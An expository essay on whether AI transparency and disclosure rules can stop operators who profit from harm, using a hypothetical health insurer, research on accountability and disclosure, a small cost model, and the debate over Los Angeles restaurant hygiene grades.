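# When AI transparency constrains operators who intend the harm

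## What is AI transparency for, and whom does it inform?

AI transparency covers the ways people outside an organisation learn what its AI systems do and how it uses them. These include published descriptions of a model and its training data, notices that software took part in a decision, reports to regulators, outside audits, and explanations of individual decisions. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents referred to transparency or explainability. People want transparency for different reasons. Engineers want to find faults, users want to know when to distrust an output, people disadvantaged by a decision want grounds to contest it, and regulators want organisations to answer for what they do.

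*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) connects calls for AI transparency to the security engineering principle that a system should stay dependable under malice, error or mischance. But a remedy for error may not work against malice, and much of the case for transparency assumes that a well-meaning organisation runs a system that fails by accident, someone points out the failure, and the organisation repairs it. The harder case is an organisation that wants the harmful result, or profits from it and lets it continue.

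### The same rejected claims, for two reasons

A hypothetical health insurer uses a model to score how likely each claim is to be valid. It pays the claims that score above a threshold and rejects the rest. Over a year, it rejects 10,000 claims that it was obliged to pay. Suppose this happens for one of two reasons.

In the billing-code case, hospitals use a certain code to mark a second procedure on the same day. The model wrongly treats the code as a sign of a duplicate bill, so claims with the code score low and are denied. Nobody at the insurer knows about the error, and the insurer would pay the claims if it knew.

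In the threshold case, the model reads every code correctly. Managers noticed that few patients appeal a rejection, so they raised the threshold high enough to reject 10,000 valid claims along with the invalid ones, and the insurer keeps the money.

The insurer is the *operator*, the organisation or person that uses an AI system and decides what it is for (EU law says "deployer"). A developer that runs its own system is also an operator. The patient is the *decision subject*, the person the system makes a decision about. An *accidental failure* is a harmful result that the operator did not want and would correct if it knew. *Deliberate harm* is a harmful result that the operator wants, or knows of and keeps because it gains from it. The managers in the threshold case need not feel ill will towards patients for the harm to be deliberate, as long as they know of it and prefer the money.

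In the billing-code case, the patient knows that the insurer rejected the claim, but not why. The hospital knows that the procedure took place. The insurer holds the model, the code list and the payment records, but has never examined them together. An analyst runs a tool that ranks the inputs by their influence on the score, and the same billing code ranks first for thousands of rejected claims. She checks the code list and corrects how the code is read, and the insurer pays. No outsider had to understand or threaten anything. The tip could equally have come from a patient's complaint or a newspaper, because it only had to reach the insurer.

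*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) retells a similar case at Amazon. The company trained a CV-screening model on its past hiring data, found in testing that the model disadvantaged women, and scrapped it. The bias brought Amazon no obvious gain, so the case belongs with the billing code example.

In the threshold case, the analyst can use her tool to show that thousands of valid claims sit just under the cut-off. Her managers put the cut-off there, so they learn nothing new from her report and may even be pleased by it. A patient who receives the report instead learns that the claim was valid, appeals, and perhaps wins. The insurer then pays one claim out of 10,000 and leaves the threshold where it is. The insurer will lower the threshold only if someone makes it cost more than it earns. A regulator with the power to fine, a court, employers who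 take their contracts elsewhere, or patients who appeal in large enough numbers could do this. All of them are outside the insurer, and they must receive the information, understand it, care about it, and have some means of making the insurer pay.

A rough test for telling the two cases apart is whether the harm would end if the operator, and nobody else, learned everything there was to learn. It would end in the case of the billing code but not in the case of the threshold. Anyone who proposes transparency as the remedy for the threshold therefore has to say who else would be informed and what they could do.

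The premise that few patients appeal is realistic. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, analyses what insurers reported for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the US government's marketplace for individual health insurance. In 2024, insurers denied about 85 million claims from hospitals and doctors in their own networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed, so appeals to insurers reversed roughly one denial in a thousand. The figures don't show how many of the 85 million claims were valid, and a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as duplicate or late claims. They are also no evidence that any real insurer behaves like the invented one, but appeals alone would pose little threat to an insurer that did.

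### What outsiders receive, and which outsiders

*Transparency*, strictly, is any arrangement by which people outside an organisation learn what it or its system does. This definition excludes the analyst's tool until its output reaches someone outside the organisation, which is slightly awkward because much of what engineers call transparency is internal. A *disclosure* is information that an organisation publishes or hands over, whether or not it has to, such as a table of rejection rates or the minutes of the meeting at which managers chose the threshold. An *explanation* is a statement of why a system produced a particular result. For complex models it is usually a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after the decision without making the model itself understandable.

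When an operator intends the harm, who receives the information matters more than how much is disclosed. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that users must still trust a developer that publishes everything about a language model, partly because models are complex enough to hide malicious capabilities. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish decision subjects, the public at large and commercial competitors, each with different uses for the information, and argue that asking what to disclose, to whom and when is more useful than asking whether to disclose at all. They assume for their argument that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability, and concede that securing this is a separate and complicated problem. Whether transparency constrains an operator who intends the harm depends almost entirely on that assumption.

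Some transparency duties are useless against an operator who intends the harm because they direct information to that operator. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of high-risk systems to inform the organisations that deploy them, but in the threshold case the deployer is the one party that already knows. The same duty would be very useful if the software vendor had tuned the threshold to advertise savings without the insurer's knowledge. Other duties inform a suitable party that cannot do much with the information. A 2021 Colorado law against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms requires insurers to explain their use of outside consumer data to the state's insurance regulator. The regulator keeps this information confidential, so patients and campaigners depend on it to spot problems, and O'Shaughnessy judged it unlikely to have the resources to evaluate the technical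 details for hundreds of insurers.

Anyone can read the HealthCare.gov data, which go back to the 2015 plan year, but they do not fully explain why insurers deny claims. In 2024, insurers' denial rates for in-network claims ranged from 3% to 36%, a gap worth investigating. Yet the most common reason insurers gave for a denial was "other", at 36%, and they do not report which services they denied. In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, the political scientist Fox (2007) uses the term "opaque transparency", as opposed to "clear transparency", for information that an organisation releases without revealing how it actually behaves. KFF notes that the federal government has not used the data to oversee insurers.

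### Having to answer, and having to pay

Accountability is the concept usually used to explain how outsiders' knowledge could lead an operator to stop. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Fox, building on the political scientist Andreas Schedler, divides accountability into *answerability*, the duty to give an account when someone demands it, and *sanction*, the penalty that may follow. Fox calls answerability alone "soft" accountability, and answerability with a possible sanction "hard" accountability. An organisation can be transparent without being accountable in either sense.

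Fox's example is US farm subsidies. The payment records were nominally public, but a watchdog had to invest heavily to make them usable. The resulting press coverage was impressive, yet government payments to large agribusiness corporations then went up. One case proves little about how often this happens, but it is a clear example of the public receiving and understanding information while the people with power over the money felt no need to change anything.

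In the billing-code case, answerability is enough. Someone asks the insurer why it rejects these claims, and looking for the answer leads the insurer to fix the problem. The insurer can even be its own forum. O'Shaughnessy, drawing on work by Metcalf and colleagues, describes the risks when one developer produces the information about its system, judges that information and decides what to do about it. Nobody outside can force a change, and the developer has a conflict of interest at each step. An honest operator in this position will miss some errors, but the threshold insurer would face no accountability, because the managers who chose the cut-off would also review it.

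One objection is that a duty to explain might restrain an operator before anybody reads the explanation. The US Senate reasoned this way in 1976 about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. It expected lenders who knew they must explain themselves to hesitate before discriminating. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer of one lender who said the duty made model builders ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what they relied on. Other analysts think the notices give consumers little they can act on. Even if the officer is right, the restraint comes from the outsiders whom the lender imagines reading the notice, and it should weaken if the lender learns that they never read it or can do nothing about it.

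### Shared and opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish two settings. In a *cooperative* setting, the giver and receiver of an explanation share a goal, as when engineers debug a model. Similarly, a company that develops a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it wants its explanations to be as helpful as possible. In an *adversarial* setting, their interests conflict. For example, a bank refuses a loan, the applicant suspects discrimination, and the law requires the bank to explain its decision. The bank can foresee that the applicant will use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to give a reason that nobody can contest rather than the true one. It can often do this. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) mentions explanations that blame an applicant's low income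 when income played no part in the decision. Most requests for explanations arise in adversarial settings, according to Bordt and colleagues, but much of the research on explanation methods assumes cooperation.

A setting can be adversarial when the harm is accidental and cooperative when it is deliberate, because "adversarial" describes the relationship between two parties and "deliberate" describes the operator's attitude to the harm. In the billing-code case, the insurer cooperates with its analyst but not with a patient's lawyer, whose question could lead to back payments and possibly damages. That gives the insurer a reason to play down an honest mistake. The threshold insurer, which intends the harm, may work very well with the software firm that tunes its model. Still, an operator that intends the harm will be in an adversarial setting with nearly everyone who could stop it.

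Bordt and colleagues also point out that a discloser has an incentive to be truthful if it expects to deal with the receiver for a long time and a lie would damage the receiver's trust. That incentive may be missing in a single exchange. A patient with one rejected claim is therefore very poorly placed to ask for a disclosure. A regulator that deals with the same insurer every year is better placed, if it can detect lies. Detecting them requires *verification*, a check of the disclosure by someone whom the discloser neither chose nor pays.

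O'Shaughnessy argues that policymakers choosing an approach to transparency should ask early on whether the organisations they regulate have natural incentives to act in good faith. In non-binding guidance (SR 11-7), US bank supervisors ask banks to let independent teams challenge their models at every stage. Some observers think such guidance suits finance because neither regulators nor the big banks gain from misused models. O'Shaughnessy expects the approach to do worse where industry and regulator want different things.

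He still sees a use for explanations in the adversarial case, as records of why developers made important choices, which overseers can then challenge. Bordt and colleagues call post-hoc explanations in such settings pointless or even harmful, but they are objecting to computed reasons for single decisions, while he has development records in mind. Those records seem more useful against the threshold insurer. A memo on why the cut-off moved would be far more awkward for the managers than an account of why one claim fell below it, although the managers write the memo themselves.

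### Between accident and intent

A regulator often has to judge an insurer's good faith from outside, where an insurer acting in good faith and one acting in bad faith look alike. Cofone and Strandburg propose that organisations routinely disclose an *error profile*, meaning how often a system wrongly grants something and how often it wrongly refuses, broken down by group. Random mistakes should fall about evenly on both sides. An insurer that wrongly rejects 10,000 claims and wrongly pays 500 has a marked skew. It also has a self-serving reason for that skew, because it pays for each claim it grants, while the claimant bears the loss from a wrongful refusal.

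But a misread duplicate-bill code can only turn valid claims into rejections, so the billing-code case could produce exactly the same numbers. Some skews are also justified. Criminal courts are supposed to acquit many guilty people rather than convict an innocent one, and a food-aid office should err towards feeding people. Cofone and Strandburg therefore treat the skew as a clue that shifts the burden of justification to the operator. This seems sensible, since an operator that made an honest mistake can show that fairly easily by fixing it.

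Some real operators fall between the two cases. Cofone and Strandburg stress that decision-makers need not be bad actors for their incentives to diverge from the public's. An insurer may never have compared its model's rejections with a sample that staff reviewed by hand, because review costs money and patients cannot see whether it happened. The insurer is *negligent* if it does not know about an error that reasonable care would have revealed. Telling it about the error works, as it does for an accident, but only for that error. The insurer will be just as slow to find the next one unless it has an incentive to look.

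*Wilful blindness* is closer to intent. The managers suspect that the model rejects valid claims, and they avoid finding out by cancelling the review or keeping the analyst away from the rejected claims. As with the billing code, the insurer itself lacks the information, but here it has worked to avoid it and is unlikely to welcome it.

An operator may also *tolerate harm as a side effect*. The insurer, for example, might raise its threshold to catch fraud and accept that valid claims will fail too. Cofone and Strandburg describe a similar case, PredPol, a program that predicts crime for police departments. They put its false-positive rate at 99.4% to 99.9%, depending on the type of crime. Departments complain when the program misses a crime, but the people it wrongly flags have no say in the purchase, so false alarms can persist even if no one wants them.

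A tolerated side effect should count as deliberate harm only when the operator tolerates it "because it gains". Without that condition, the definition would cover everyone who knowingly runs an imperfect system, since every threshold rejects some valid claims. Outsiders might well accept an insurer's decision to tolerate 200 wrongful rejections if the only alternative is to review millions of claims by hand. They are unlikely to accept 10,000 wrongful rejections that the insurer tolerates because a cheap second check would mean paying those claims. Operators have an interest in where that line is drawn, which is why Cofone and Strandburg would not leave such trade-offs to them. Transparency should let other people judge the trade-off, and for that they need to know the cost of the second check as well as the number of wrongful rejections.

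The grades also matter in court. O'Shaughnessy notes that parts of US anti-discrimination law require proof that the defendant intended to discriminate, and that US courts have not usually treated training a system on biased data as evidence of intent. Negligence is easier to prove, and under strict liability, which applies to unusually dangerous activities among other things, a victim need not prove fault. An operator that intends the harm therefore benefits from appearing merely careless. Outsiders can respond without settling what the operator knew in the past, by sending it the evidence and keeping a dated copy. If the insurer then pays the 10,000 claims, the patients get their money, whatever the insurer had intended. If it is still rejecting the same claims a year later, it can no longer say that it did not know.

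## What would make an operator who profits from a harm stop when it is disclosed?

An operator who profits from a harm already knows about it, so disclosure can stop the harm only through what other people do when they learn of it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) describes the chain of events this requires. It compares 18 disclosure policies, concentrating on eight US ones that other researchers had already evaluated. The book calls such policies *targeted transparency*, meaning rules that make organisations publish specific, standardised facts in order to reduce a specific risk, as nutrition labels do. Unlike a safety standard, which specifies what a company must change, a disclosure rule lets the company decide how to respond (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004, *The Political Economy of Transparency*).

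The *action cycle* is their account of how published facts could still produce change. Kosack and Fung (2014), in *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, a review of attempts to improve schools, clinics and other public services, set it out in four steps:

1. At least one group of people can get the information, understand it and care about it.
2. These people act differently because of it, for example by switching to another provider or by protesting.
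3. Their actions affect the discloser in a way that matters to the discloser.
4. The discloser responds by fixing the problem, and doesn't resist or game the measure.

The policy fails if any step fails. In the billing-code case, the insurer can complete all four steps by itself in an afternoon. In the threshold case, the first three steps require outsiders, and the fourth requires the insurer to give up money.

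### Where an unwilling operator can break the cycle

Disclosure is easiest to block while legislators are still deciding what organisations must publish. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that hospital errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, and it recommended that hospitals publicly disclose errors that caused death or serious injury. Groups representing doctors and hospitals formed a coalition against the idea, and the proposed law never got out of committee. Six years later, according to Fung and colleagues, nearly all the information was still in hospital files, if anyone had collected it at all. The hospitals did not want these errors to happen, but an operator that wanted the harm could lobby in the same way and would have more reason to.

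If the law passes, the operator can publish true facts in a form that few people can use. US employers must give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals, and one evaluation found that workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained. Disclosures can be hard to understand without anyone intending it, so an operator who makes them confusing on purpose can easily pass it off as an accident.

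People who understand the information also need to be able to act on it. The chemical labels had little impact partly because workers found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade managers to use other substances. The threshold insurer could exploit this by selling its plans through employers on long contracts, so that a patient who learns about the threshold can't easily leave. Information may also arrive too late. Large US companies must announce plant closures and mass layoffs 60 days ahead, but managers decide long before that, and Fung and colleagues rate the policy ineffective. Companies can also avoid giving notice by laying off fewer than 50 workers at a time.

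The third step matters most for an operator who profits from the harm, because even large numbers of people can act without hurting the operator. Fung and colleagues argue that disclosers change only when they expect users' reactions to affect core goals such as profit, market share or reputation. A polluting company may respond to bad publicity and unhappy employees, but is unlikely to respond to neighbours who quietly move away.

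Their best illustration is mortgage lending. US banks must publish their mortgage loans by race, gender, income and neighbourhood, and community groups use the data to look for discrimination. Banks ordinarily had little reason to react. But when a bank wanted to merge with another, it had to satisfy the community lending requirements of a separate law, the Community Reinvestment Act, and its executives suddenly became very sensitive to the same figures. The disclosure was no better in a merger year, but critics could now hold up the merger.

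Even an operator under real pressure may find it easier to improve the reported figure than its conduct. Some hospitals that must report deaths after surgery avoid the sickest patients, and some teachers whose schools must report test results teach to the test or help pupils cheat. Weil, Graham and Fung add in *Targeting Transparency* (2013) that companies may try to avoid detection, undermine the rules politically or bribe officials. If regulators judged the threshold insurer by its denial rate, it could approve thousands of small claims, keep rejecting the expensive ones, and report a much lower rate.

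Fung and colleagues say explicitly that the theory does not require disclosers to share the public's goals, as long as users' reactions make it profitable for them to behave as though they did. An insurer that cares only about money can still lower its threshold, and may do so before the public reacts, because managers sometimes anticipate the reaction.

But the theory implies that disclosure suits some harms badly. Each discloser chooses its own response, so the results will vary, and Fung and colleagues recommend disclosure only where that variation is acceptable. Congress banned leaded petrol, rather than requiring labels and leaving the choice to drivers, because it was not prepared to leave some communities' children more exposed to lead than others. The same reasoning would favour forbidding an insurer to reject claims it knows are valid, and using disclosure to catch violations.

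### Operators who feel no shame

Publicity can hurt people even if nobody switches supplier or goes to court, because most people dislike looking bad. Fox argues that if transparency works through shame, it may have little influence on the shameless.

Kosack and Fung retell a story by the development economist Lant Pritchett. In 2006 Pratham, an Indian education charity, tested the children in a village in Uttar Pradesh and presented the dismal results at a public meeting. A parent who had kept his son out of the fields for five years so that the boy could attend school accused the headmaster of betraying them. The headmaster answered that "the children of donkeys are also donkeys" and that nobody could expect his school to teach them. The parents had understood the results and confronted the man responsible, but he didn't care what they thought.

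He might have cared a good deal about the opinion of an official who could dismiss him. Shamelessness often depends on the audience, and an operator may not care what the people it harms think but still worry about its customers, investors or professional peers. This is a problem for decision subjects, who are often not the customers. The threshold insurer's managers could ignore angry patients for years and still be embarrassed by one call from a large employer. An operator that values no one's opinion would have to face some other consequence.

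Fox's contrast between clear and opaque transparency concerns a different failure. He calls transparency opaque when the information doesn't reveal how an organisation behaves, is released only in name, or turns out to be unreliable. Clear transparency gives people reliable information about an organisation's performance, including who is responsible for what. He thinks it can lead to answerability, but not to sanctions by itself.

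Opacity and shamelessness need different remedies. If the threshold insurer publishes only an average denial rate across all its plans, legislators can demand a breakdown by service and the date of every change to the threshold. Better data would not have changed the headmaster's behavior. A shameless operator that is forced to disclose its conduct clearly will be exposed, but it may carry on.

### Five worlds and sixteen experiments

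Kosack and Fung's review offers evidence on how often the cycle works when the people in charge don't want to change. They found 66 studies of transparency and development outcomes, and examined the 16 that tested an intervention experimentally. Eleven of the 16 interventions succeeded. They sorted the interventions into five "worlds", according to whether users could go elsewhere and whether the providers of a service, or the officials above them, were willing to improve it.

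| World | How information could lead to change | Experiments | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing providers | Users switch to a better one | 2 | 2 |
| No competition, willing provider | Users and provider solve the problem together | 0 | – |
| No competition, unwilling provider | Users put pressure on the provider | 10 | 6 |
| Unwilling provider, willing officials | Officials force the provider to change | 3 | 3 |
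| Nobody willing | Protest or elections change the officials' incentives | 1 | 0 |

Where users have a choice, the cycle from disclosure to response is short. Researchers distributed report cards on schools' results in Pakistani villages where parents could choose between public and private schools. Test scores rose by a modest 0.10 standard deviations, and private schools cut their fees by 21%. The schools had reason to respond even without goodwill, because each stood to lose pupils.

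The ten experiments with unwilling providers are less encouraging than their six successes suggest. In the most famous, researchers in Uganda gave communities score cards on their local clinics, and villagers and health workers met to agree on improvements. The study covered 50 rural health centres, according to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* A year later, deaths among children under five were 33% lower in the treated communities. But Kosack and Fung concede that in several of the most successful experiments, the providers either were more willing than the researchers had expected or became more willing along the way. The Ugandan health workers had probably been slack or short of ideas, so they resemble the insurer with the misread billing code more than the one with the raised threshold.

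The Ugandan result also looks less secure now. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson 2026) tested citizen pressure on health workers in a large field experiment in Uganda. It found modest gains in treatment quality and patient satisfaction, but no effect on child mortality or on how many people used the clinics. It also found no evidence that citizens monitored or punished health workers more than before. People received the information, but the second step of the action cycle didn't happen.

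The three experiments with willing officials come closest to deliberate harm, since all of them dealt with people diverting public money. Two studies covered newspaper campaigns in Uganda that told communities how much school funding they were owed and how much had arrived. Less money went missing afterwards, probably because communities complained to higher officials about the local ones, and the central government had already signalled that it cared. The third study, in Indonesia, compared two ways of monitoring village infrastructure projects. Closer monitoring by villagers reduced theft from the wage budget but not from the materials budget. Government audits, whose results officials read out at village meetings, reduced losses on materials too.

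Kosack and Fung expected this world to be harder than the one where users confront providers directly, because a longer chain of people has to act. Instead, three out of three cases succeeded here, compared with six out of ten there. The samples are tiny and the difference could easily be luck, but it suggests that against someone who is taking money, one superior with the power to punish helps more than a short chain.

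*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster 2008) reports an experiment in India in which a non-governmental organisation recorded whether government nurses were present at their health centres, and the government cut the pay of the worst absentees. At first this worked extremely well. After a few months, the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence did not count. Eighteen months after it began, the scheme had no effect. The organisation could still show who was absent, but the administrators had removed the penalties.

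J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, concludes that such incentives quickly collapse if supervisors have any discretion over how to apply them. It also notes that patients didn't come more often even while staff attendance was up, so the scheme would have done little for health even if it had lasted.

The experiments also suggest what an operator should have to disclose. Giving people information about what a provider put in, such as staff attendance or money received, nearly always succeeded, with the nurses as the one exception. Giving them information about results, such as test scores, mostly failed unless users could choose another provider. This is probably because results have many causes, so the headmaster could blame poor scores on the children. Similarly, an insurer can blame careless hospitals for a high denial rate more easily than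 for its own decision to raise the threshold.

Kosack and Fung warn that 16 studies can't settle any of this and that their scheme is not predictive. The experiments also concern schools, clinics and village projects, mostly in poor countries. None involves a company with lawyers and a public relations department, which would presumably be better at resisting.

### A small model of the operator's choice

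An invented model can show how these pieces fit together. It comes from none of the works above, and its numbers are only illustrative.

The operator gains *B* by continuing the harm. It loses *C* once outsiders know, which covers lost customers, damages, fines for the harm itself, and shame if it feels any. If it conceals the harm, somebody catches it with probability *d*, and it then loses *C* and also pays an extra penalty *F* for the concealment. It has three options:

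- It stops, which yields 0.
- It discloses the harm and continues, which yields *B* − *C*.
- It conceals the harm and continues, which yields *B* − *d*(*C* + *F*) on average.

An operator that simply picks the highest number stops only if both ways of continuing yield less than 0. That requires *C* > *B* and also *d*(*C* + *F*) > *B*. The first condition says that the harm must cost more than it earns once people know about it. The second says that hiding it must cost more than it earns as well. With *B* fixed at 10 and *F* at 20, three combinations of the other two values lead to three different choices:

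| *C* | *d* | Stop | Disclose and continue | Conceal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | −2 | Disclose and continue |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0 | −20 | 5 | Conceal |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0 | −20 | −15 | Stop |

In the top row, the operator has no need to lie. Everybody learns about the harm, the reaction costs the operator 4, and it keeps 6. Raising *F* from 20 to 1,000 would change nothing, because *F* applies only to concealment. Under a transparency law with severe penalties for false reports but no consequences for the harm, the operator would report honestly and continue the harm. The Indian nurses ended up in this row once exempt days had cut *C* to roughly zero, and Fox's farm subsidy case looks similar.

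In the middle row, outsiders would punish the harm heavily if they knew about it, but they rarely find out. With *C* at 30 and *F* at 20, stopping becomes the best choice only when *d* rises above 10/50, or 0.2. If *d* stays at 0.1, legislators could get the same result by raising *F* above 70. Fung and colleagues similarly call substantial fines for missing or false reports essential, but not enough without rigorous enforcement. So *d* depends largely on verification, and *C* comes from the first three steps of the action cycle.

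Raising *C* alone can backfire. Suppose *d* is 0.2 and *F* is 20. With *C* at 4, the operator earns 6 by continuing openly and 5.2 by concealing, so it continues openly. If campaigners then organise a boycott that raises *C* to 25, continuing openly yields −15 and concealing yields 1. The operator starts concealing, the harm continues, and the campaigners lose their information. But the boycott has also cut the operator's profit from 6 to 1, so a little more verification would now stop it.

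Opaque transparency is a fourth option. The operator in the bottom row, which would otherwise stop, might publish figures that are accurate but so vague that outsiders react only mildly, at a cost of 4. Because it hasn't lied, it doesn't risk *F*, and it keeps 6. The two conditions therefore work only if the law defines disclosure tightly enough to rule this out.

In an accident, *B* is zero or negative. *B* has to mean the gain as the operator counts it, because the two insurers keep the same money from their 10,000 rejected claims. The honest insurer does not count money it owes to patients as a gain, and the error brings complaints and takes up staff time. If its *B* is −1, continuing openly yields −1 − *C*, and concealing yields −1 − *d*(*C* + *F*). Both are below 0 even if *C*, *d* and *F* are all zero, so the insurer stops as soon as it finds out. If *B* is exactly zero, any cost is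 enough to make stopping the better choice.

*B* can also change once the operator knows about the harm. For example, the insurer might leave the billing-code error in place to avoid the expense of replacing its whole claims system. *B* would then be positive, and the accidental harm would have become deliberate.

### What the model leaves out

The operator in the model chooses once, while a real insurer faces the same regulator every year. Repeated dealings can give a discloser a reason to be honest, as Bordt and colleagues argued, but they can also help the operator. The gain from the harm arrives every year, but public anger may come only once. An operator that gains 10 a year for five years and loses 30 once still comes out 20 ahead, even though the loss *C* is three times the yearly gain *B*. Regulators can avoid this problem by repeating a fine for as long as the harm continues.

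The model also treats the operator as one person. Inside the threshold insurer, managers may collect bonuses for lower payouts while shareholders pay the fine years later. The managers' *B* is then positive even if the company's total is negative, and they will continue unless the penalty reaches them personally. But each clerk or analyst who knows why the threshold moved could tell a journalist, which raises *d* without any inspection. Supervisors can also weaken deterrence by shielding staff from penalties, as the Indian health administrators did when they protected their nurses from a penalty that the government had approved.

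Finally, *C* and *F* apply only to an operator who can be identified. Someone who uses a cloned voice and an untraceable account to trick people into sending money loses nothing when the victims describe the fraud in full. In such cases, a duty to disclose can bind only those the authorities can find, such as the company that sells the cloning tool.

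## What did restaurant hygiene grades achieve?

Fung and colleagues rated restaurant hygiene grades as one of only two "highly effective" disclosure policies in their review. Their evidence on the grades came entirely from Los Angeles County. Restaurants are also a fairer test of an unwilling discloser than they might seem. Hardly any owner wants to poison a customer, but an owner can know that the fridge is too warm and put off replacing it to save money. That owner deliberately tolerates harm, and so is more like the threshold insurer than the insurer with the misread billing code.

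### A letter in the window

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, which came into force on 16 January 1998. For years, county health inspectors had visited each restaurant about twice a year, at random times. They started each restaurant at 100 points and took off a fixed number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. Now they also left a card, which the restaurant had to hang in its window in clear view of customers. A score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, and a restaurant below 70 got a card showing its score.

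*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection results, sales tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the grade cards were introduced. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score, presumably because customers never saw the score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Adjusted for changes in the scoring rules, inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or about 5%.

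The difference between an A and a C is nearly 7% of revenue, or roughly $17,000 a year for the average restaurant in the sample, which took in about $260,000. The loss of profit would be smaller, since a restaurant that serves fewer meals also buys less food. Many owners would clean their kitchens to avoid that loss. But an owner who saved more than that by neglecting hygiene could post the C and change nothing, like the operator in the model who discloses the harm and continues.

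Some restaurants could hide their cards, at least for a while, because each of the county's 88 self-governing cities decided whether to make display compulsory. In the cities with voluntary display, Jin and Leslie could not distinguish the revenue effects of an A, a B, a C and a missing card. In theory, customers should assume the worst about a restaurant that shows no card, which gives every restaurant except the worst a reason to show one. Economists call this unravelling. Jin and Leslie suspect that news coverage had led people to think display was compulsory everywhere, so customers assumed that a restaurant without a card hadn't been inspected yet. A restaurant with a B could therefore hide its card and pass for an A. Scores still rose by 3.25 points in these cities, perhaps because owners expected display to become compulsory.

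Cleaner kitchens explain only part of the rise in scores. After the grade cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think this was most likely because inspectors overlooked small violations to spare restaurants a B. So they also examined faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls, which are harder for an inspector to ignore because the next one might ask why nobody had recorded them. These violations fell by about 19%, which suggests that restaurants made some real improvements. The other evidence of real improvement came from hospitals.

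### The dispute over foodborne illness

In 1998, Los Angeles hospital admissions for illnesses that nearly always come from food fell by 13%, while those in the rest of California rose by 3%. With statistical controls, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced these admissions by 20%.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. In 61% of the debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the study's result on foodborne illness. The three researchers had believed the result too. But while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County, they found that hospital admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20% effect reliably. They went back to Los Angeles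 to find out why an effect had been detectable there. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26, and added the reports of foodborne infections that California requires doctors and laboratories to file.

The longer data show a salmonella epidemic in Southern California, one of the largest outbreaks in the state's history. It peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from a single egg ranch. Egg producers introduced testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, when cases were already falling, and they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had missed. In Los Angeles, reported salmonella cases fell from 25.2 per 100,000 people in 1994 to 20.0 in 1997 and 16.1 in 1998. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, they fell from 24.8 to 20.3 and then to 12.0.

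The researchers also ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy. San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades, and the others had no grades at the time. The method still detected an "effect" statistically indistinguishable from the one in Los Angeles, so it was evidently picking up something other than grades.

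The statistical model also had a problem. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, and their model assumed that these illnesses and foodborne ones followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In fact, foodborne admissions there were falling and the others were rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect vanished. When they compared it with California as a whole, some of the effect remained until they added campylobacter, a very common foodborne infection that the original study had left out.

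Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, defended their conclusion. They still found a pronounced fall in foodborne illness in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but accepted that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested this could be because the Los Angeles cards also reduced illness in neighbouring counties. According to their critics Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Jin and Leslie also agreed that results from the corrected model were more trustworthy. The critics conceded that such a spillover would undermine a comparison with neighbouring counties, but noted that it would undermine the original design as well.

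The eggs seem a much better explanation for the decline than a spillover from the cards. The decline began years before the cards, and Jin and Leslie's method also detects the effect across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, when most restaurants in Los Angeles itself had not yet received a card. A spillover is conceivable, since a restaurant chain might clean up all its branches at once.

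The Seattle trial measured reported illnesses instead of hospital admissions. It had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall, and Handan-Nader and Ho report that it found no evidence of any health benefit. That is fairly strong evidence against an effect of the size claimed for Los Angeles, but the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

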